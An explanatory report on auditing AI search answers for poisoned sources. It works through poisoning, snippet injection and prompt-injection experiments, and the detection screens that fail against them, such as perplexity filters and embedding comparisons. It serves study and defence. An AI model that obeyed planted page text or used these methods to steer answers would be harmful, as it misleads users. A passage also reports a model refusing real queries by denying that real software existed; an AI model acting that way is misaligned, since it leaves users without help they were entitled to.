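# Auditing AI search answers for a single poisoned source

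## How a search answer is built, and who can audit it

AI search tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity respond to a question with a search answer, a short text that a language model writes from web pages it has just retrieved, usually with links to some of them. Older search engines returned a ranked list of pages for the user to read. Anyone can publish a web page that an AI search tool may find. A poisoned page is a page, or a passage added to an existing page, written to make search answers state what its author wants. An honest page is a retrieved page that was not written for that purpose, though it may still be mistaken.

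Here, auditing a search answer means finding out whether a poisoned page changed it and, if so, which page. How much an auditor can determine depends on how the tool built the answer and how much of that process the auditor can see.

### From the question to the links

These tools use retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches for documents related to the question and gives their text to a language model, which uses it to write an answer. All the text the model has when it writes, including the question and the retrieved documents, is called the context.

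*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a series of steps. The system turns the user's question *q* into a set of search queries *Q′* = {*q₁*, …, *qₙ*}, and a search engine returns a set of web sources *S* = {*s₁*, …, *sₘ*}. The system summarizes each source, and the model writes the answer from the summaries. Each sentence *lᵢ* of the answer *l₁*, …, *lₖ* has a set of citations *Cᵢ* drawn from *S*, which can be empty. The scheme does not require *Cᵢ* to include the sources that shaped *lᵢ*, and this causes much of the difficulty of auditing.

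Rewriting the question is the least visible step. Google's guidance for website owners calls it query fan-out and gives an example in which a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations*, measured this step from outside. They sent 651 questions about US home internet, 13 times each, to the small models behind their ChatGPT and Gemini data, using the companies' paid programming interfaces (APIs) for developers. ChatGPT split each question into about four keyword-style queries, kept 43% of the user's words, and added a brand the user had not named to 28% of the queries. It also wrote new queries every time, so an auditor who repeats a question does not repeat the search. Between two runs of the same question on the same day,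 the queries overlapped by 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%.

A page enters the process when one of these queries retrieves it. For Google's AI features, the page must already be in Google's search index and eligible to appear there with a snippet, the line or two of text under a search result. The engine then ranks the pages it has found. Chen and Koudas found that, on average, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages its own search ranked first and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. An auditor cannot rebuild the list of retrieved pages with an ordinary search engine, since 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries.

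Next the system cuts the pages down to text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) treats this content extraction as a separate stage between retrieval and writing, and tools do it in quite different ways. Some models get only the snippets. OpenAI's developer documentation describes reasoning models that can also open a page or search within it, under a cap on how much text the search may return. In newer versions of the tool described in Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, the model writes and runs code that filters the search results before they reach the context. Even a high-ranking page can be lost at this stage, in whole or in part. The extract may leave out a planted sentence, or keep it and leave out the replies beneath it that called it nonsense.

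The model then writes the answer, drawing on both the context and what it learned in training. In the test by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT cited 22,315 page addresses, and its search had returned every one of them, so a link shows that the tool retrieved the page. The absence of a link shows very little, because most retrieved pages get none, and a page can supply the substance of a sentence that links elsewhere or has no link.

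### Three kinds of poisoning

To affect an answer, a poisoned page must be returned by the search and then used by the model. Mochizuki and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. People who want to influence search answers meet the generation condition in different ways, and each way leaves its own traces.

The simplest kind of poisoned source is a page that looks like any other reference page but makes a plausible false claim. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) tests defences against this kind of misinformation, which is fluent and well structured and contains no garbled or machine-targeted text. GEO stands for generative engine optimization, the practice of writing pages so that AI tools will pick them up. People use the same techniques to promote accurate pages, so signs of optimization do not by themselves show that a page is poisoned. In *From Public Posts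 to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues made up a concept, wrote test posts about it in the style of ordinary evidence, and published them through normal accounts on public platforms. Most of the ten AI search platforms they watched cited the posts within a week.

A second method is to add a promotional passage to a genuine page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this on a research agent, a program that runs many searches and writes a report. They took the search snippet of a real Reddit discussion about food in Austin, Texas, and appended one sentence recommending "Sol Azteca", a restaurant that does not exist, for Mexican food. They made the change inside a test system and did not alter the live web. The agent then recommended Sol Azteca alongside real restaurants and cited the Reddit thread.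 The web address is genuine, the site is well known and nearly everyone who wrote on the page did so in good faith, so the source would pass an audit that checks only whether it is a real, established page.

Prompt injection is text in a page that the model follows as an instruction instead of reading as information, such as a line directing any AI system to recommend a certain product. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes it from false content and optimization because the attacker embeds commands, while the other two supply material for the model to evaluate. An injection can still have the same commercial aim as a planted restaurant tip. Microsoft's security researchers reported in February 2026 that 31 companies had put hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Those instructions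 were in a link the user clicked, not in a poisoned search result. Finding injection text on a page doesn't prove an attack. When Google scanned an archive of public web pages for injections, many of the hits were research papers and security articles about prompt injection.

These kinds of poisoned source can overlap, since a Reddit comment can carry a false claim or an injection. In every kind, someone wrote the text to influence the answer, and that intent distinguishes them from two other ways a false sentence can get into an answer.

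A bad answer that comes from a single page can be an honest error. Google's AI Overviews, the search answers above its ordinary results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. Zhang and colleagues trace the advice to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit, whose author was not trying to steer an AI tool. Any method that looks for the page behind a bad answer would find this joke just as it would find a poisoned page, so telling them apart takes evidence about the author.

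An answer can also contain the model's own invention, a statement that comes from no retrieved page. Inventions are hard to recognise, because a sentence that no cited page supports is not necessarily false or invented. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the user had not mentioned, Chen and Koudas found no cited page that named it. Many of these names probably came from the model's memory, because among brands with equal support from cited pages, the odds of a mention were 5.8 times higher for those the model already associated with the question. But the model can remember a brand correctly, and some of the names may have come from pages it read and did not cite.

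### The filter example

An invented case lets us compare the checks on the same material. Someone asks an AI search tool how often to change a water-filter cartridge. In this case, the correct interval is six months, and the manufacturer has recalled one production batch, number 7. The tool retrieves five pages.

| Page | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | Change the cartridge every six months | Honest |
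| B | Change the cartridge every six months | Honest |
| C | Change the cartridge every six months | Honest |
| D | The manufacturer has recalled batch 7 | Honest; the only page to report it |
| E | Change the cartridge every 24 months | Poisoned |

The answer reads: "Change it every 24 months [E]. Batch 7 was recalled [D]."

Page E is a tidy maintenance guide that makes a plausible false claim and contains no instructions to the model. Both sentences of the answer look equally well supported, because each relies on and links to a single page that does contain what the sentence states. But the sentence about the interval is false, while the one about the recall is true and possibly the most useful thing the user will learn.

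An audit must catch page E without also rejecting page D, which is harder than catching E alone. A rule that removes every claim resting on a single source would remove both the 24 months and the recall, and a rule that accepts every claim with a matching link would keep both.

### Three auditors

The reader can see the answer and open the pages it links to, as they stand at the time of the click. In the filter case, these are pages D and E. The answer does not link to pages A, B and C, which contradict the 24-month figure, so the reader does not see them. A reader who knows nothing about filters has no particular reason to look for other pages.

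An outside reviewer, who might be a researcher, a journalist or a consumer body, can also repeat queries and run tests through a company's API, but the information returned varies by company. OpenAI returns on request the complete list of addresses the model consulted, which is usually longer than the list of citations, and in most cases the search queries. Anthropic returns the queries and the address and title of each result, but it encrypts the page text and quotes at most 150 characters from a cited source. Google's developer documentation shows the queries and the cited addresses, but no list of everything the model read. In the filter case, a reviewer using OpenAI's API could learn that the tool had consulted A, B and C, open them, and notice the conflict. A reviewer using Google's would see only D and E, as the reader does.

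The reviewer is testing a fresh run, which uses new queries and may retrieve new pages. Chen and Koudas also caution that an API may not behave like the consumer product that gave the original answer.

The operator is the company that runs the tool. It holds the model and the retrieval log, which lists the queries sent, the pages returned and the text the model read. With both, it can rerun the same model on the same context, with and without page E, and compare the results.

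| | Reader | Outside reviewer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and links | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewritten queries | No | Usually, for new runs | Yes |
| Pages retrieved but not cited | No | With OpenAI and Anthropic; not with Google | Yes |
| Text the model read | No | Short quotations at most | Yes |
| Test without a given page | No | Roughly, where the API can block a website | Yes, on the original context |
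| Probability the model gives a sentence | No | Only by repeating the question and counting | Yes |

The table describes an operator that has kept its log. The operator can use the log to trace where the 24-month figure came from, but not to determine how long a cartridge lasts. For that it needs evidence from outside the log, as anyone else would.

European law is starting to give outside reviewers some of the access that operators have. On August 31, 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that these duties include independent audits and data access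 for vetted researchers, and that AlgorithmWatch already uses such access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. The access is for research into systemic risks, such as risks to elections or public health, so it seems better suited to a study of thousands of answers than to a complaint about one. A person who gets a wrong answer about a water filter will probably still have to start from the two links.

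## How much one poisoned page can change an answer

Skew is the difference between the answer a system gave and the answer the same system would have given without the poisoned page. In the filter example, the user reads that the cartridge lasts 24 months. Without page E, the tool would have relied on pages A, B and C and would probably have answered six months, so page E skewed that figure by 18 months. The sentence about the recall would have been the same without page E, so page E did not skew it.

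This comparison is counterfactual because only one of the two answers exists. AI search tools also give different answers from run to run, so a careful comparison uses rates instead of single answers. Let *p₁* be the probability that an answer contains a claim when the poisoned page is available, and *p₀* the probability when it is not. The skew towards that claim is *p₁* − *p₀*. Suppose the operator reruns the filter question many times and gets "24 months" in 80% of the runs with page E and 5% of the runs without it, perhaps because the model confuses this filter with another one. The skew is then 75 percentage points. Of every 80 wrong answers given with page E available, at least 75 would have been different without it, and up to five might have been wrong anyway.

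Skew differs from error. If an honest page is mistaken, an answer that repeats the mistake is wrong but not skewed. If a company plants a page that leads an answer to name its own filter instead of an equally good one, the answer is skewed, even though everything in it may be true.

A reader sees the answer produced with page E on the web but can't see what the tool would have answered without it. Asking again does not help much, since page E is still there and the tool writes new queries each time. Some researchers therefore control the search results and run the same questions with and without the poisoned page. Others plant a name or phrase that exists nowhere else, which makes *p₀* zero, so a single appearance in an answer is enough to show skew.

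### One false article in an invented web

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) controlled the entire web that their agents searched. They used GPT-5 to generate four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, about invented organisations, court cases and events. A model can't remember facts about these, so it has to work from what it finds. As a further check, they asked GPT-5 each question four times without search and dropped any that it answered correctly at least twice, which left 587 questions.

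Six OpenAI models then acted as search agents. Each search returned the titles, snippets and domains of ten articles, and the agent could open any of them in full. It had up to 100 rounds of searching and reading. In one condition the search engine worked normally, and in the other the researchers put one false article at the top of the first set of results. The false article contradicted the true answer with details such as invented statistics, studies or quotations. Several other articles contained the true facts, and the agent could still find all of them.

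| Model | Correct, normal search | Correct, false article first | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 46.9 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 31.7 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 23.4 |

Each percentage covers 5,870 runs. The two smallest models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition.

The agents hardly changed their behavior when their sources conflicted. GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 search and reading calls per question in the normal condition and 6.61 with the false article. The models' stated confidence stayed high even as their accuracy fell sharply, so a reader could not have used that confidence to spot wrong answers. More searching did not guarantee a correct answer either. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 calls to build a timeline of regulations and still put the events in the wrong order.

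People who used the same search tool, without knowing which condition they were in, scored 98% with normal results and 93% with the false article. Shah and Ozgur tested only a small sample from one of the four worlds. They treat it as a check that the questions are answerable. The sample is too small to measure how much better people are at this than models.

The very large drop measures how often agents lost the right answer, which is not quite the same as how often they adopted the false one. Some agents failed in other ways, as when o1 made ten calls and then reported that the data were incomplete. Because the world was invented, models also could not check pages against what they had learned in training. On the real web, a model that had learned that filters last six months might doubt page E. The researchers gave every model the same plain prompt, with none of the checking steps that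 a commercial product may add. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The false article always came first, so the experiment did not test the effect of a false page lower down.

### One unreliable page among real results

A false page can do damage even from the bottom of the search results. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) took real search results, normally five per search, and added one unreliable page at the end. A language model wrote these pages to fit 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, prompt injection, covert advertising, bias and harmful output. The researchers tested 17 models, running each case three times. Another model checked each answer against a list of signs that the unreliable page had worked as intended.

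The worst result was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest setup, where the system searches for the user's exact words and passes the results to the model. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could choose its own searches, and to 57.4% in a research agent that breaks the question into parts. The best result was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it chose its own searches. Across all 17 models in the simplest setup, misinformation succeeded in 72.9% of runs and prompt injection in 55.3%. When GPT-5 chose its own searches, it resisted every injection but was still misled by some of the other pages. A page like E, which only makes a false statement, is therefore harder for these models to resist than a page that contains instructions for them.

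These percentages don't estimate how often search answers go wrong in daily use, because every test case had already produced the bad answer in at least one model. Dong and colleagues kept a case only if Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave the bad answer with the unreliable page and did not give it without the page. The comparison without the page ensures that the page caused the failure in the trial run.

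Their results are also relevant to the agents in the invented web that barely searched any further. When GPT-4.1-mini could decide how much to search, about 74% of attacks succeeded at every limit from three searches to nine. When the researchers forced it to use all its searches, the rate was 49.9% with three and 36.7% with nine. The poisoned page appeared only in the first set of results, so each further search added more material to weigh against it. At least for this model, stopping early was part of the weakness.

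An unreliable page can damage an answer without making it look worse. A model rated how helpful a user would find each answer, not whether it was true, so it was in roughly the position of a reader who does not know the subject. When agents chose their own searches, their answers averaged 92.2 out of 100 with the unreliable page and 91.4 without it.

Dong and colleagues also compared answers with and without search. On 1,000 yes-or-no health questions, with no pages planted for the test, turning search on reversed the answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. This comparison can show that the web changed an answer but not which page did it, because it removes every page at once.

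### One forged page and thirteen newer models

The most direct evidence on models from 2026 comes from *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents*, which tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The single-page test replaced the first of up to ten real search results with a forged page that recommended a particular brand, listed invented credentials and looked as though an institution had published it. On average, the agent endorsed the brand in 14.2% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini never endorsed it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 18.2% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 27.3%. Three forged pages that agreed with one another led to endorsements more often than one page did.

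This is far below the rates for the older models, but the task was different too. An agent deciding whether to recommend an unfamiliar brand can fall back on brands it remembers from training, which the agents in the invented web could not do. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per question, which suggests that the GPT models did something like this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and answered from the rest.

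Counting only outright endorsements also misses smaller changes. The researchers also ran every question without a forged page, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it leaned towards what the attacker wanted. The forged page failed to win an endorsement in 491 runs, but in 47 of those the answer still scored at least 0.3 higher than the one produced without it. Together with the 81 endorsements, that makes 128 of 572 runs, or 22%, in which the answer shifted noticeably. Some of the smaller shifts are ordinary variation between runs, because attacks that hid text in a page's code almost never succeeded, yet about 2.5% of their failures showed shifts of the same size. In the filter case, the answer might become "every six to 24 months, depending on use". This would not endorse Page E's figure, but the user would still change the cartridge too late.

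The position of the forged pages made no significant difference for Gemini 3 Flash. That test used three forged pages at a time, so the finding may not hold for one. Together with the SafeSearch result, though, it suggests that pages below the top result can also be dangerous.

The software around the model made a large difference. When the researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, the success rate of the single forged page rose by 31.8 percentage points. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, running the model inside OpenClaw lowered the rate by 11.4 points. The researchers did not find out which part of OpenClaw caused these changes. So even if an outside reviewer knows that a product runs on a resistant model, they still have to test the product itself.

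A model that resists forged pages can also fail to help when the search results are real. The researchers asked ten questions about installing add-ons for OpenClaw, using only real search results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which no forged page had fooled, gave no useful answers, and in eight cases it denied that OpenClaw or that kind of add-on existed. On less risky versions of four of the tasks, the denials stopped, but most of the answers were still not useful. A search tool that treated every unfamiliar claim this way might well reject page D along with page E.

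### A sentence added to a forum page

In all the experiments so far, the researchers put the poisoned page into the search results themselves. On the real web, an attacker has to get it there. Zhang and colleagues measured this step separately when they added promotional passages to existing forum pages. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source research agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. For each agent and topic, they picked the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs. Their software added about 13 words naming something that does not exist to the page's snippet, but only when the search engine returned that page.

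The passage has to meet both the retrieval condition and the generation condition, so the chance of success is a product:

Pr(mention) = Pr(passage reaches the agent) × Pr(mention, once it has reached the agent)

| Agent | Passage reached the agent | Report named the invented entity, all runs | Report named it, once reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
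| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The abstract gives 38–51% as the share of generated reports that cite the attacker's text. In the detailed results, this range comes from the last column of the table, which gives the share of reports that named the invented entity among runs in which the passage had reached the agent. Over all runs, the range is 22–37%. This lower range shows how often an attack on one page succeeds, while the higher one is useful to an auditor who already knows from a retrieval log that the passage was in the context.

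The report about Mexican food in Austin came from Co-STORM. Without the added sentence, the agent praised Matt's El Rancho, Suerte and El Naranjo, among others. With it, the agent again began with Matt's El Rancho, then moved on to Casa Garcia's and Cazuela's, and then called Sol Azteca "highly recommended". Sol Azteca is clearly skew, because the restaurant is invented and no other source could have supplied the name. But Casa Garcia's and Cazuela's may have appeared only because the agent searched differently that time. Someone who compared the two reports without knowing which sentence the researchers had added would see several new names and have no reason to suspect Sol Azteca over the others.

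The attack's success depended heavily on the topic. Once the passage had reached the agent, Co-STORM named an invented roadside assistance service in 67% of reports and STORM named it in all of them. For an invented cryptocurrency, the rates were 30% for Co-STORM and zero for STORM. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical about unknown cryptocurrencies. The attack could not begin for weight-loss supplements because no forum page turned up often enough.

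A short passage has an advantage in a snippet of about 25 words because it makes up a third of the text. The researchers therefore repeated the attack with whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long. This time they altered three pages per topic, adding a passage of about 130 words to the end of each. The passage made up at most 3.9% of the text the agents retrieved, but they still named the invented entity in 30–53% of the reports the passage reached, or 18–31% of all reports. None of the three systems removed the irrelevant parts of a page after retrieving it.

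In another test, with 460 questions adapted from supplement forums, one altered page led Co-STORM to name a nonexistent compound in 46 reports (10%). The altered passage reached the agent in only 99 runs, so nearly half of those runs produced a report naming the compound.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might do better. Zhang and colleagues only compared what commercial products cite, because attacking those products would have meant planting false text on the live web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research, which suggests that the same forum comment would be much more likely to get into Gemini's answers than OpenAI's.

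### Posts on the live web

Liu and colleagues published posts on the live web about invented topics chosen to do little harm. They wrote markers (distinctive names, phrases or numbers) into each post so that they could trace the text. Before publishing, they asked all ten AI search platforms about each topic and required that fewer than 5% give a specific answer. One such answer out of ten would be 10%, so a topic passed only if no platform gave one. When a marker later appeared in an answer, the posts were almost certainly its source.

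They tried three topics, published one post about each on nine publishing sites, and questioned the platforms daily for a week. Eight of the ten platforms, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI search, cited a post about the invented concept within seven days. The rates below count only answers from the day a platform first cited a post.

| Topic | Platforms that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers containing a marker |
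|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Over the full week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited a post and 7.5% contained a marker.

No honest page competed with the posts about the invented concept, so a platform that searched for it could find only the researchers' text, if it found anything. The result shows that ordinary posts can get into live search answers within days, but it doesn't show whether a false page can beat true ones. In the filter case, by contrast, pages A, B and C all contradict page E.

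The posts did much worse on the other two topics, where they had more competition from existing material. People had already written a good deal about the opinion topic, and questions about which product to buy bring up real products. Liu and colleagues think that existing material dilutes the effect, but they do not claim to have isolated the cause, because the topics differed in other ways too. Even on the opinion topic, a marker shows only that some of the post's wording reached the answer, not that the answer's position changed.

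Citations and markers often did not appear together. Perplexity cited posts about the invented concept in 37.1% of its answers but never repeated a marker, so there is no sign that the posts' distinctive claims reached those answers.

Most of these tests used several posts per topic. In a separate test, the researchers put a single article about another invented topic on Sohu, a Chinese web portal, and asked each of the ten platforms five questions. They counted 24 citations of the article. A similar topic with 20 articles on Sohu got 128 citations, so the first article added far more citations than each later one did on average, although this compares two different topics.

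The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. For five little-known places, the researchers published one article on a site that AI search tools often cite and a conflicting one on a site they rarely or never cite. The article on the popular site showed up first every time. In the best case, the conflicting version needed 20 posts before any platform picked it up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog got no citations in a week.

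None of this takes much money or skill. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research method, and the firm published 13 posts within 28 minutes. An hour later Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, cited one of the posts and repeated its markers. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. In another test, the researchers deleted all their posts after eleven days. Doubao was still citing them on day 15, when a reader who followed the link would have found no page to check.

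### False claims and the models of late 2026

*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested AI agents that carry out scientific research by planting a dataset to compete directly with an existing one. The planted dataset came with only an unsupported description file, yet it determined the conclusions in 62.0% of runs with Gemini, 55.3% with Claude and 31.3% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It worked equally well whether it was built to refute a hypothesis or to exaggerate it. Some agents ignored the existing dataset, and others began to question its methods. The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs. Choosing a dataset is a different task from writing a search answer, but these agents had an alternative available, as the tool in the filter case does.

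Developers report large improvements in resisting prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted instructions planted in outside content 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so failures fell from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 480. In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Anthropic reports that the biggest gains in its agent safety tests of Claude Opus 5 were in resisting injections. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and Gray Swan's estimated chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

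These tests measure whether an agent obeys instructions it finds in a page or file. In the SafeSearch setup where GPT-5 chose its own searches, it resisted every injection but not every other kind of unreliable page, so a good score on injections is weak evidence about false claims. The experiments with plausible false claims used models released before GPT-6 Astra. The claims succeeded in no runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in well over half of runs with some of the others. Page E contains no instruction for a model to refuse, so to resist it, the model has to notice that three other pages give a different number and find a reason to believe them.

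## What text screening and repeated queries reveal

An auditor usually has one answer and doesn't know whether a poisoned page affected it. If one did, the planted text might read oddly, or the answer might change when someone repeats the question.

### Surprising text

A standard screen for planted text measures its perplexity, which is how surprising the text is to a language model. (The search tool of the same name is a separate matter.) The model reads from left to right and gives each token, a word or piece of a word, a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens *w₁*, …, *wₙ*,

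perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *w₁*, …, *wᵢ₋₁*) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores high.

This screen works against attacks in which software searches for a string of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen output, whether or not the string makes sense. In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 methods of editing a product description to make a language model rank the product higher. Three of the methods used this kind of search, and their edits raised the description's perplexity to between 1.6 and 9 times the original. Persuasive text written by a language model moved products further up the ranking than these edits did, and most of it lowered the perplexity.

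Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with the promotional sentences they added to forum pages. They scored 300 snippets with an added sentence and 300 clean snippets of the same length in three ways. The first was perplexity under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The second, log-rank, measured how far down GPT-2's list of likely next tokens the actual tokens came. The third was Binoculars, a detector of AI-written text that combines the scores of two models.

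They summarised each test by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Counting *low* perplexity as suspicious, the AUROC was 0.675 for perplexity, 0.650 for Binoculars and 0.615 for log-rank. In about two pairs out of three, the genuine forum text was less predictable to GPT-2 than the text with an advertisement in it. A filter for unpredictable text would therefore remove mostly clean snippets.

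Reversing the filter would not help much, because it would still get a third of the pairs wrong and would penalise every well-edited page. In the filter example, a perplexity filter might well remove page D, a recall notice that may be full of batch numbers and dates, and keep page E, a tidy maintenance guide.

An auditor could also use Binoculars for its original purpose, finding AI-written pages. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) reports that lowering the tool's false alarm rate from 5% to 1% raised the share of AI-written text it missed from 20% to 27% on one test set and from 33% to 42% on another. Even a perfect detector of AI text would not show whether a page is poisoned, because honest publishers also use AI to write pages and a person can write a poisoned one.

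### Having a model read each page

A language model can instead classify each page by its purpose, but this takes one extra model call per retrieved page. Zhang and colleagues counted 5.9 extra calls per question for OmniThink, 12.5 for Co-STORM and 28.4 for STORM, raising the agents' total calls by 33–61%. Screening only user-written pages would add 7–11%, but would miss a page like E on an ordinary website.

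Screening accuracy depends heavily on the kind of manipulation. Nimase and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, whether each product description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They set the threshold so the model flagged 6% of the original descriptions.

| Edit to the description | AUROC | Edits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations added | 0.98 | 76% |
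| Statistics added | 0.96 | 74% |
| Several styles combined | 0.91 | 31% |
| Summary for AI readers added | 0.83 | 18% |
| More authoritative tone | 0.72 | 10% |

An AUROC of 0.91 can overstate how well a filter would work, because it averages over every possible threshold, including those that would flag a large share of honest pages. A working filter has to use one threshold, and here it missed more than two thirds of the combined edits. For the last three kinds of edit, over 90% of the products that the edit had moved to first place got past the filter. The threshold also transferred badly: when the researchers set it to flag 5% of the originals in four collections, it flagged 43% of the originals in a fifth collection.

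Screening with more specific questions can work much better. *SCI-Defense* (Yu and Zeng, 2026) had a model score five persuasion devices, such as appeals to authority, urgency and comparisons with rivals. On 1,152 manipulated texts from Amazon product categories and web pages, the system caught 89.6% of one type of attack and 96.2% of another, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. But it may miss page E, which gives a number in the same plain style as pages A, B and C and does not need to persuade anyone that one filter is better than another.

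Recent models are good at screening text for prompt injection. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked first on all three text versions of the test pages. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-alarm rate among the frontier models, at 3.8–4.8%. Its F1, which combines the share of injections found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 84–87 out of 100. The frontier models cost between $18.95 and $180.61 per 1,000 pages. Chen and Koudas measured an average of 26 pages per question for ChatGPT, so screening that many would cost roughly $0.50 to $4.70 per question. If Opus 5.5 had the same false-alarm rate on ordinary search results, it would wrongly flag about one page per question.

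A separate screening step can help even when the same model also writes the answer. In *BrowseSafe++*, models that followed a page's injection during a task flagged that page as an attack in 74% of cases when asked only to detect attacks.

Smaller classifiers are cheaper to run but inconsistent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that a public classifier, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but 30% and 67% of harmless outputs from software tools in two benchmarks. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), another classifier, Prompt-Guard-86M, caught 90% of malicious texts but also flagged 69% of harmless ones. Many of these false positives were documentation and how-to guides, because an instruction to a person looks much like an instruction to a model. Such a classifier might flag the honest pages in the filter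 example for instructions like "Change the cartridge every six months."

False alarms matter more if poisoned pages are rare, as *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) notes about its own detector. Suppose one retrieved page in 1,000 is poisoned and a screen does as well as *SCI-Defense* did on the harder type of attack. Out of 100,000 pages, it would catch about 90 of the 100 poisoned ones and flag about 1,200 honest ones, so only 7% of the flagged pages would be poisoned. An operator could reasonably use such a flag to rank a page lower or inspect it more closely, but it would be poor grounds for accusing a publisher.

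In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied rewrites that keep a page's facts but add the statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing that AI search tools favour. Their defence trains the ranking step to prefer original pages to rewritten ones, and gives the answering model written guidance on choosing sources. It cut the attacks' average success rate from 50.3% to 6.2% while preserving 94.1% of the use of honest evidence, so the rewriting evidently leaves a pattern that a model can learn. But as Li and colleagues say, optimization and manipulation use the same mechanism and differ in intent. To object to page E, a screener would need to know or find out how long the cartridge lasts.

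### Comparing whole answers

Auditors can also check the finished answer for signs of poisoning. For every successful attack with one altered page, Zhang and colleagues compared the poisoned report with the clean report on the same question. They used an embedding model to turn each report into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. As a baseline, they compared clean reports on the same topic with one another.

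| Agent | Poisoned report and its clean version | Clean reports on the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 0.857 | 0.723 |
| STORM | 0.889 | 0.796 |
| OmniThink | 0.858 | 0.758 |

The poisoned reports were closer to their clean versions than clean reports on the same topic were to one another. A second measure, which compares texts token by token, gave the same result with smaller gaps. A check that flags reports that look unusual for their topic would therefore miss the poisoned ones.

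However, the baseline compares reports on different questions, so some of the gap comes from the questions and not from the attack. A stricter test would compare two clean reports on the *same* question. If those had a similarity of 0.95, a similarity of 0.857 would look suspicious after all.

Even the stricter test would probably miss a single planted claim. Suppose a report's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings, weighted by length. Co-STORM's reports averaged 547 words, and the sentence recommending the invented restaurant Sol Azteca has 16, about 3% of the total. If the similarity between that sentence and the rest of the report is 0.5, the reports with and without it have a similarity above 0.999. On this rough calculation, most of the distance between 0.857 and 1 comes from ordinary differences between two runs. In the filter answer, replacing "six" with "24" changes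 only one word, and the embedding doesn't reflect that the user will act on that word.

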